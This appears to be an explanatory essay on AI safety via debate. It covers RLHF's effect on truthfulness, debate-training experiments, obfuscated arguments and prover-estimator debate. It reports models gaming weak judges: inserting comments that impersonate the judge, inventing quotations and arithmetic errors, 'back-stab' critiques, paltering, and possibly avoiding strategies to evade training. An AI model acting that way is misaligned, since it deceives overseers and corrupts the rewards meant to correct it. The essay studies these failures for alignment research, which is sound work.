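Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity *r* is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1:

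| Speaker | Claims about the four statements | *r* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | true, true, false, false | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Lies about everything | false, false, true, true | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Exaggerates once | true, true, true, false | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Ignores its beliefs | true, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |

The honest speaker and the complete liar have the same index because both base what they say on what they believe, and only the sign of *r* distinguishes them. For step 6, a change of sign would mean that training had reversed the link between belief and assertion, and an index near 1 would mean that training had removed it.

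Liang and colleagues measured *p* by asking the model a multiple-choice question and recording the probability of the first token of its reply. This method compares two kinds of output and doesn't use activations. The multiple-choice answer is an imperfect measure of what the model represents as true, because the model might answer the question in one role and a customer in another, and training could affect both.

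In their main test, Liang and colleagues compared models in a simulated shop before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. A customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the price. The assistant knows that the cheapest product has the feature, knows that it lacks it, or has no information either way. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

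| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that training reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than its knowledge of the truth. That is plausible here because the relevant fact was in the prompt and the assistant only had to repeat it. A debater often has to work out the facts, and training might also change how much effort it puts into that.

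RLHF also increased what Liang and colleagues call paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, and its estimated harm to customers nearly doubled. But people often disagreed about which replies counted as paltering, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The index cannot detect paltering because a paltering model claims only what it believes.

Earlier probing experiments suggested that post-training moves a model's representation of sycophancy away from its representations of other types of truth. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that the representations used by probes can drift during reinforcement learning, so a probe fitted before training may become less accurate.

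### Early experiments with an opponent

Nobody contradicted the model in these experiments, so the chance of exposure, *e*, was only the chance that a hurried reader or an uninformed customer would notice the problem. Debate is supposed to raise *e* by rewarding an opponent for pointing the problem out.

The first encouraging results came without any training. Khan and colleagues had debaters produce several candidate arguments and kept the most persuasive. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) describe the main result of that study as judges identifying the truth better when debaters are optimized to persuade. Part of the benefit may have come from the story, which only the debaters could read.

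Arnesen, Rein and Michael then trained debaters on questions about the same kind of stories, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their training significantly raised judge accuracy, which earlier attempts to train debaters had not done. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that has a 50 percent chance of being right. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers, debate was the only protocol in which more skilled models made the judge more accurate.

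Both experiments assigned each debater a side, so a debater given the wrong answer had to defend it or lose. The judge's greater accuracy shows that training helped the debater on the correct side more than its opponent, but it doesn't show that either debater would choose to be honest.

Reedi and colleagues illustrate how judges might become more accurate without debaters becoming more honest. They kept the model's weights fixed and improved its prompts through tournaments, starting with 35 prompts in seven families, including "Rationality" and "Deception". After each round they discarded the weaker half and had a language model write variants of the rest. In one setting, prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.89. In another run, the rationality prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last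 two. This was a single run, and the family names describe what the prompts asked for, not what the debaters said. Still, it suggests that a short experiment could end before deceptive strategies catch up.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

The most thorough test of debate training so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human rater. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task well.

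Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticized it. Each could reason privately before writing what the judge would see. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the debating model could at the start, but the debating model soon overtook it. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct, and the votes set the rewards. If six votes favored Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

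The researchers compared this arrangement with training Alice alone before the same judge, and with rewarding her directly for correct answers. Only the last used an answer key during training. The table gives the highest accuracy on problems held out from training.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the other two methods. Kenton and colleagues estimate a probability of 0.9987 that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak under debate and declined without the critic. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so the peak is of little use if accuracy falls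 soon after.

They measured the judge's performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct solutions the judge accepts and incorrect ones it rejects. FP is the number of incorrect solutions it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to correctness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct:

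| Situation | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge works fairly well | 60 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Alice exploits the judge | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Bob exploits the judge | 20 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

In all three rows, Alice is right equally often. Her reward alone would suggest that she did best in the second.

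Without a critic, training moved toward the second row. The judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 60 percent of the way through training, nearly all her solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice did not develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

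Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both improved at first and leveled off roughly 40 percent of the way through training, and no clear cycle appeared. The comparison covered only versions close together in training, so it could have missed a slow cycle.

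### How the reward changed each role

Alice and Bob shared all their weights, so training could not give one a truth variable without giving it to the other. But their behavior diverged, with Alice giving more correct answers and Bob becoming less likely to concede that she was right.

Bob's default instructions made him an "Honest Broker" whose primary duty was to the truth. He was told to confirm correct solutions and to raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but also quibbled over ambiguous wording in the problems. Kenton and colleagues instructed another version of Bob to make the strongest possible case against Alice, and after training the two versions behaved the same way.

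This is unsurprising given the reward. When Alice is right and Bob says so, he will probably receive almost nothing. If he attacks her solution anyway, he gains when the judge accepts the attack and loses nothing when the judge rejects it. Suppose Alice is right in 75 of 100 debates and the judge accepts 10 percent of attacks on correct solutions. Attacking then wins Bob an extra 7.5 debates on average. A better judge would reduce this gain, but even with a perfect judge, Bob would receive the same reward for dishonesty as for honesty. In Irving and colleagues' original game, both debaters could give the same answer, whereas here Bob wins only if the judge rejects Alice's.

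In a further experiment, training also overrode an instruction to be dishonest. The researchers told Alice to give a wrong final answer. At first she made unexplained leaps and sometimes wrote that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as usual. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

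Alice's recovery is the closest this experiment comes to showing that honesty is easier than dishonesty. But Alice also recovered without a critic, so debate did not cause the recovery, although it again gave better peak accuracy and a more reliable judge. An instruction is also easier to unlearn than a dishonest strategy rewarded in earlier training, and the researchers left tests of such strategies for later work.

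Bob did not recover in the same way when they told him to mislead a judge they had weakened by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to short replies. He invented arithmetic errors and bluffed, the judge often believed him, and training did not correct the behavior. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

Bob invented quotations when he faced this weakened judge, even without instructions to mislead. With a rebuttal from Alice, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the standard judge without one. But Alice resorted to capital letters and accusations in her rebuttals, so the improvement in verdicts did not come from more honest speeches.

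Two other results are less favorable to the idea that training will favor a truth variable. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for correctly classifying Alice's solutions, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. Bob's main difficulty was therefore convincing the judge of the truth, and a clearer internal representation of truth would not remove it.

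When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the benefits of verified rewards carried over much less well to new problems, but the ability to please the judge carried over almost as well as before. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. A trick that works on the judge for every question may therefore be easier to learn than the truth about each one, even if honesty takes less effort within any single debate.

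### Critics that win with bad arguments

Debate kept the judge reliable only when Bob's critiques had a length limit. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues then penalized critiques over 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits kept the game balanced. They believe debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The limits also prevent an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

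In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) gave critics more freedom. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticize solutions to competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. As in the DeepMind experiment, the proposer chose its own answer. Its accuracy rose during training to a level between the results for consultancy and verified rewards, as the researchers had expected.

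In the version where both sides spoke twice, the judge became much less accurate. After about 50 steps it increasingly rejected correct solutions, as in the third row of the invented table. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in strong, emotive language, which Wells and colleagues call "spurious critique". It would often say in its first speech that the solution appeared correct and then denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply, which they call "back-stab". Both strategies appeared more gradually when the judge was the same model as the debaters.

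The training method may explain why the proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected most of its correct work. For each problem, Wells and colleagues sampled eight debates and subtracted the proposer's average reward from each of its rewards. Suppose four of the eight proposals are correct, and the judge accepts 20 percent of correct proposals and 5 percent of wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.125, so correct proposals score 0.075 above it on average and wrong ones 0.075 below. Training still favors correct proposals as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones, even if it rarely accepts either.

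Wells and colleagues blame the critic's incentive to oppose every proposal and its advantage in speaking last. But Bob had both in the main DeepMind experiment, and the judge remained reliable. Kenton and colleagues point instead to the easier problems in Wells and colleagues' experiment, which the model could mostly solve before training. The word limit may matter at least as much, since Kenton and colleagues' critic came to dominate the game when there was no limit. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right, and Wells and colleagues present theirs as an illustration based on a single random seed. Possible remedies include penalizing a critic when the proposer shows that its objection is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

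### When a critic helps the judge

A critic can also help without any training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the critic agree or disagree with a proposed solution, and both sides could win. They measured the judge by macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, and compared debate with consultancy:

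| Debater and judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's view as though it were testimony. The last two changes in the table are not statistically significant. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers say, and the critic's greater ability and the judge's checking always occurred together. *When does debate help a weak judge*,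 a June 2026 update that adds mathematics problems, describes the result as a minimum level of ability that the judge must have.

The main benefit was that judges accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. The opposite happened to the judge that Wells and colleagues used. The critics here had not been rewarded for winning and were free to agree. Their usefulness is evidence that a strong model can tell a weaker judge what is wrong with an answer, but not that it will keep doing so once training rewards it only for successful objections.

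Researchers also disagree about whether training the critic is worthwhile. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) approximated training by sampling many speeches and keeping those that did best with the judge. Improving only the proposer, against a fixed critic, worked about as well as improving both. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, training against a frozen critic was no better than having no critic.

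The difference may come from the methods. Wells and colleagues note that sampling finds only behavior the original model already shows fairly often, while reinforcement learning can gradually reach behavior the original model would almost never show. A fixed critic might handle ordinary mistakes but fail against a trick the model learns over a long training run.

### Accurate judges, honest answers and honest critiques

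These experiments measured different things, and success on one measure does not imply success on another. A judge can be accurate even though one debater lies, if the other exposes the lie. A generator can give correct answers while the critic lies about them. A judge can also ignore an honest critic.

| Experiment | Judge's accuracy | Generator's answers | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Improved | None, since sides were assigned | None, since sides were assigned |
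| Kenton and colleagues | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Correct more often | Valid objections mixed with quibbles, few concessions |
| Wells and colleagues | Fell | Correct more often | Mostly spurious |
| Elasky and colleagues, no training | Improved in three of five pairs | Unchanged, since nothing was trained | Useful in the same three pairs |

For debate as a training method, the generator's results matter most, because a developer would probably deploy the generator without a critic. Two independent experiments found that its answers became more accurate after debate training. This is encouraging, but accuracy could rise either because the generator more often gives the answer it represents as true or because it has become better at finding the right answer. Training on verified answers, with no critic and no judge to persuade, raised accuracy more than debate did. The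 improvement from debate could therefore come entirely from better mathematical skill rather than greater honesty.

Critiques give the clearest evidence against step 6 as a general claim. Bob learned to stop conceding even when he was instructed to be honest, and the critic in the other experiment learned to condemn everything. Some of their attacks may have been sincere, because a trained critic might come to see flaws everywhere. But Bob's invented quotations are hard to explain as sincere, and he classified solutions successfully under a different reward, which shows that the same model could have told many good solutions from bad ones.

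None of these debate studies reports reading the debaters' activations, so none tests whether honest debaters succeed because they can use a truth variable. There also seems to be no published study that reads activations while training models to debate. *Latent Debate* (2025) studies a single model and interprets its internal processing as a debate.

### Reading the debaters during training

A direct test would combine debate training with the probing methods from earlier experiments. It needs a model with open weights, questions with known answers, and a judge whose likely verdict differs from the truth often enough to tell the two apart. Wells and colleagues used a set-up close to this, and they put the cost of a 100-step training run at about $250.

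The researchers would train copies of one model in three ways: with a judge and a critic, with a judge alone, and with verified answers. They would save each copy at regular intervals and, at every stage, record its activations just before Alice commits to an answer and just before Bob decides whether to attack it. They would also present the same answers in a neutral prompt, to separate what the model represents from the effect of its role.

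The probe would have to learn from debates in which the model argues the true side of some questions and the false side of others, because a direction fitted to neutral text can reverse when a model argues. The researchers would test the probe on new questions. They would keep a copy from before the debater's training and fit a new probe at each stage, to see whether the truth representation has changed or been lost. A third probe would predict the judge's verdict. It should disagree with the truth probe on questions where the judge is usually wrong, and the debater's choice on those questions would show whether it follows its representation of the truth or of the verdict. The researchers would use the probes only to measure the models, not as part of the reward.

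The link in step 6 then becomes a number. Let *t* be the truth probe's score for Alice's answer, scaled so that +1 means true and −1 means false, and suppose Bob attacks with probability

σ(*b* − *kt*)

The weight *k* measures how much Bob's decision depends on what he represents as true, and *b* measures his general readiness to attack. With *b* = 0 and *k* = 3, he attacks 95 percent of the answers he represents as false and 5 percent of those he represents as true. With *b* = 3 and *k* = 0, he attacks 95 percent of both. If training preserves the link, *k* should stay well above zero. Bob concedes less often after training, so *b* has probably risen or *k* has probably fallen, but we can't tell from transcripts alone whether he still represents an answer as true when he attacks it. The same calculation for Alice would show whether she ever submits an answer that she represents as false.

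Finally, the researchers would have to find out whether the truth variable helps honest debaters more than dishonest ones. They could instruct one debater to be honest and another to defend wrong answers, and have each play many debates against the same opponent. They would then repeat the debates with the truth direction subtracted from the debater's activations, and again with a random direction subtracted as a control. The results might look like one of the last two rows here, where all the numbers are invented:

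| Direction removed | Honest debater wins | Dishonest debater wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% |
| Random | 59% | 49% |
| Truth, if it mainly helps honesty | 45% | 48% |
| Truth, if it helps both equally | 45% | 35% |

In the third row, removing the truth direction eliminates the honest debater's advantage, as the truth-variable explanation predicts. In the fourth, both debaters lose 15 points and the honest one keeps its lead, so the lead must come from something else, such as the judge's own knowledge. If removing the direction changed neither debater's result, the probe would probably have found a quantity the debaters do not use, although they might also store the same information elsewhere. Repeating the comparison at each stage of training would show whether any advantage for honesty persists as the debaters learn what convinces the judge.

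## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate

A debater that has stayed honest through training can still lose if it can't say where its opponent's argument fails. Step 7 of the inference requires the truth variable to help the debater find the flaw by marking as false the specific step that decides the debate.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how the problem came up when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They revised the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or ambiguous, but found no rule that dealt with long arguments containing a fatal error that neither side could find.

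### How the flaw gets lost

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Bob knows that she is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice picks a number X in that range and argues in two steps:

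1. RSA-2048 has no factor between 2 and X.
2. It has no factor between X and its square root.

One step must be false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could find the factor after about 1,024 answers by repeating the question on smaller and smaller ranges, but no known method can factor such numbers in a practical amount of time. Whichever step he attacks, Alice splits it again, and they almost always end at a small range that really contains no factor.

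Bob can only say that Alice's argument must fail somewhere. Alice can say the same about his proof that the primality test works, so the judge hears two long arguments and two vague objections. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would make a real debate fail. Bob might convince the judge that an error in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Failure to find an error would then be evidence for his proof, while failure to find a factor would be only weak evidence for Alice's argument.

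In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano could not easily tell the honest and dishonest arguments apart. Honest arguments also ran to dozens of steps, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how well hidden the flaws were.

Their recipe for such arguments is general. A debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. In formal logic, Alice can split any claim P using an unrelated proposition B that has an even chance of being true:

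| P | B | "B implies P" | "If B implies P, then P" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false |

The two new claims together imply P. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and Bob can't tell which without knowing whether B is true. If Alice splits every claim seven times, using a new proposition each time, she has 128 claims, and each has a 1 in 128 chance of being the false one. Bob needs seven yes-or-no answers to find it, and he can't get any of them from a truth variable that marks P as false.

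A network can learn that a conclusion is false without examining the steps of a particular argument for it, just as Bob can test whether a number is prime without looking for a factor. Barnes and Christiano make a similar point about experts, who may reach an answer quickly using concepts learned from experience. Those concepts may not help them find an error in an argument built from simpler ideas that a layperson can follow.

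### A signal for every step

A model might also have some signal for the truth of individual steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument has 100 steps and one flaw, and that Bob's signal flags 95 percent of false steps and 5 percent of true ones. The average number of flagged steps is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.9

On average, about one flagged step in six contains the flaw. If Bob can attack only one step and picks a flagged one at random, he finds the flaw in about 19 percent of debates. That is much better than the 1 percent he would find by guessing without the flags, but he still fails to refute Alice's false conclusion in about four debates out of five.

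With a graded signal, Bob could do better by attacking the step that looks most likely to be false. The next table assumes that the scores of true and false steps form bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the signal above has an AUROC of 0.99.

| AUROC for single steps | Chance that the most suspicious of 100 steps is the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 77% |
| 0.82 | 13% |
| 0.50 | 1% |

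The middle row matches the best probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on statements about lists of five cities, and truth directions were even weaker on some arithmetic. A probe with a respectable benchmark score may therefore be of little use for finding one bad step in a long argument.

These figures also assume that the signal's errors are independent. If the flaw is one of ten similar steps and the signal always flags all ten or none, Bob sees an average of 14 flags, and only about one in fifteen marks the flaw. Suppose he rephrased every step, read the signal again, and attacked only a step flagged both times. He would find the flaw about 80 percent of the time if the second reading's errors were independent of the first's, but still only 19 percent of the time if the signal repeated its errors.

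Some steps may give no signal. A network that hasn't computed whether RSA-2048 has a factor in a certain range can't represent the answer, so the false step looks like the others and Bob again has a 1 percent chance of finding it.

In self-play, Alice and Bob are the same network, so Alice can also use the signal to make her flaws harder for Bob to find. She can rewrite each step it flags until it flags none. Her conclusion is still false, so her argument still contains at least one flaw, which the signal misses. The 95 percent detection rate doesn't cover this case, because it applied to false steps that nobody had selected to avoid detection.

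### Rewarding doubt about the whole argument

Even when Bob can't locate the flaw, a truth variable for the conclusion lets him report low confidence in the argument as a whole. Suppose he believes exactly one of 100 steps is false but can't tell which, so he gives each step a 99 percent chance of being true. Treating the steps as independent would then imply a 37 percent chance that they are all true, when he believes the chance is zero.

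Under the classic rules this report wins Bob nothing, because he has to choose a step to attack. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game that rewards it. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. Alice breaks her case into a few subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of them being true or false.
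3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim that the judge can check.

Alice earns a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with one drawn at random according to Bob's opening probability. After that, she gains when Bob's probabilities at one stage conflict with his estimate from the stage before in the direction she predicted, and loses when they conflict in the other direction. At the last stage, the judge's verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities, and Alice receives

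*s*(*v* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's probability for the final claim, *v* is 1 if the judge finds it true and 0 if not, and *s* is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims that the judge can check. One subclaim is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true.

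| Alice's prediction | Reward if her chosen subclaim is true | Reward if it is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

Alice picks a true subclaim nine times out of ten, so she gains nothing on average from either prediction. In this game she has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, whereas under the classic rules Bob has to find the flaw in her argument. A truth variable that covers only the conclusion is now useful to Bob, because he can reject the conclusion and spread his doubt over the steps.

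Bob's doubts also have to reflect what Alice knows. If she knows that nine of the subclaims are true, she can pick one of those, say "too low", and gain 0.1 every time. In a discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says that a guarantee of this kind requires Bob to know what Alice knows. He suggests using similar models for both and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or her context. That access could expose a flaw that Alice planted deliberately, but it can't reveal one she can't find herself.

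Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that keeps her from gaining much from wrong answers. His probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them from the truth. The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting any error that Alice could detect. Nobody could run this procedure, because it needs the true answers, so the proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but not that training would find it. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each stage. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

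### Stability

The same tactic lets a dishonest Bob attack a correct argument. Suppose all ten of Alice's subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob says that exactly one is false and again gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. His estimate for each subclaim is off by only 10 percentage points, but his claim that one is false implies that her true conclusion is certainly false.

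Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need honest arguments to be stable. Let ε be the largest probability that any single subclaim has the wrong truth value. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are combined,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε

In Bob's attack, ε is 0.1 and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ must be at least 10. An argument that needs all *q* of its subclaims has a ρ of *q*, which makes it as unstable as an argument with *q* subclaims can be. Arguments with more evidence than they need are more stable. Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning her claim takes errors in about a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is about 4 however many studies there are.

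To make up for small errors that add up to a large one, the game multiplies the rewards by ρ at each stage. An honest Alice can then count on an average reward of at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1)

where *d* is the number of times the debate moves to a smaller claim. If she splits her case into ten subclaims and each of those into ten more, *d* is 2. Her guaranteed reward is 1/64 if ρ is 4 but 1/1,000 if ρ is 10, compared with rewards of up to 1 at the last stage. Training on long arguments in which every step matters would therefore have a very weak signal to learn from.

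A developer could run the game with a lower ρ than such arguments need. Bob might then defeat some correct answers, but Alice would still have no incentive to give wrong ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. They suggest that empirical science may often provide stable arguments, while mathematical proofs usually depend on every step.

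In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that the game doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She argued that a judge could always avoid being misled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was to still accept long, correct arguments that depend on every step, and the stability condition excludes those. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they don't know whether most questions have stable arguments.

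The theory's original proof contained an error because it defined stability using each subclaim's probability given the others. A July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

Early training results are discouraging but provide little evidence about obfuscation. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play the prover and estimator in debates about long passages. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60 percent and the prover hardly changed during training. A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model contained subclaims with little connection to the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou used shallow debates, did not measure obfuscation, and do not regard the results as refuting the theory.

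### Honesty at equilibrium in the safety case

Buhl and colleagues wrote their 2025 safety case sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind. They imagine an AI agent that does research in an offline data center, sends out something like a scientific paper, and is then reset. The argument that it is safe has four parts:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the game.
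2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent can't do serious harm with so few errors.

In a hypothetical case, an agent takes 200 actions and gets 1 percent of them wrong, making two errors on average. That would be tolerable if sabotaging a project took at least 20 errors.

Obfuscated arguments could undermine the second part. If they win debates, the best strategy includes giving wrong answers, and bringing the debaters closer to equilibrium could make the agent less reliable. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate to prevent this, but they list as open problems whether it works and whether real research questions are stable.

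Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so this part of the case depends on which answers the game rewards, not on whether the agent has a truth variable. A truth variable is more relevant to the first part, because it could make an honest strategy easier to find in training. But even there, they warn that a model might avoid trying certain winning strategies so that training can't reinforce them, and they know of no reliable way to rule this out. They also worry that a model may need very large arguments to justify knowledge it gained by recognizing patterns, which would make obfuscation easier.

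### Whether training would lead debaters to obfuscate

Even if a debater can produce obfuscated arguments, training may never lead it to do so. Whether it can depends on the subject and on what the debaters know. The factoring example shows that such arguments exist, and the physics debates suggest that people can construct them for ordinary questions. Barnes has since said her recipe might not work for arbitrary claims. She also thinks the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

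She hopes for a protocol that can detect when debaters would notice a flaw if there were one. A signal for individual steps could help if Bob could show that it works on steps of the relevant kind, because if it then flagged no steps, that would be evidence that the argument is sound. Showing that a model has a truth direction for simple statements doesn't establish that the signal works on steps of that kind.

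Whether training leads debaters to obfuscate depends on which tactics win and which are easy to learn. Barnes and Christiano note that obfuscation is less obviously useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater can also be ambiguous or change the subject. Wells and colleagues trained critics that learned to condemn every solution. When a tactic this simple wins, training gives a debater little incentive to construct elaborate arguments. Debaters might become more likely to obfuscate if developers block the simpler tactics or use better judges.

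Truth probes bear on this second question only indirectly. If a truth variable makes honest arguments easier to produce, training might settle on them before the model learns to obfuscate. But honesty is easier largely because a liar must keep its false claims consistent, and an obfuscated argument needs very few false claims. In the 128-claim example, Alice makes 127 true claims, one false claim that she can't identify, and a false conclusion. She doesn't have to invent a consistent set of false facts, and her truth variable clearly marks only the conclusion as false.

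A probe on that conclusion could reveal that Alice doesn't believe it, even if she has hidden the flaw well. But an overseer would have to trust the probe on a question too hard for people to label. If that trust were justified, the overseer could use the probe to reject the answer without a debate.
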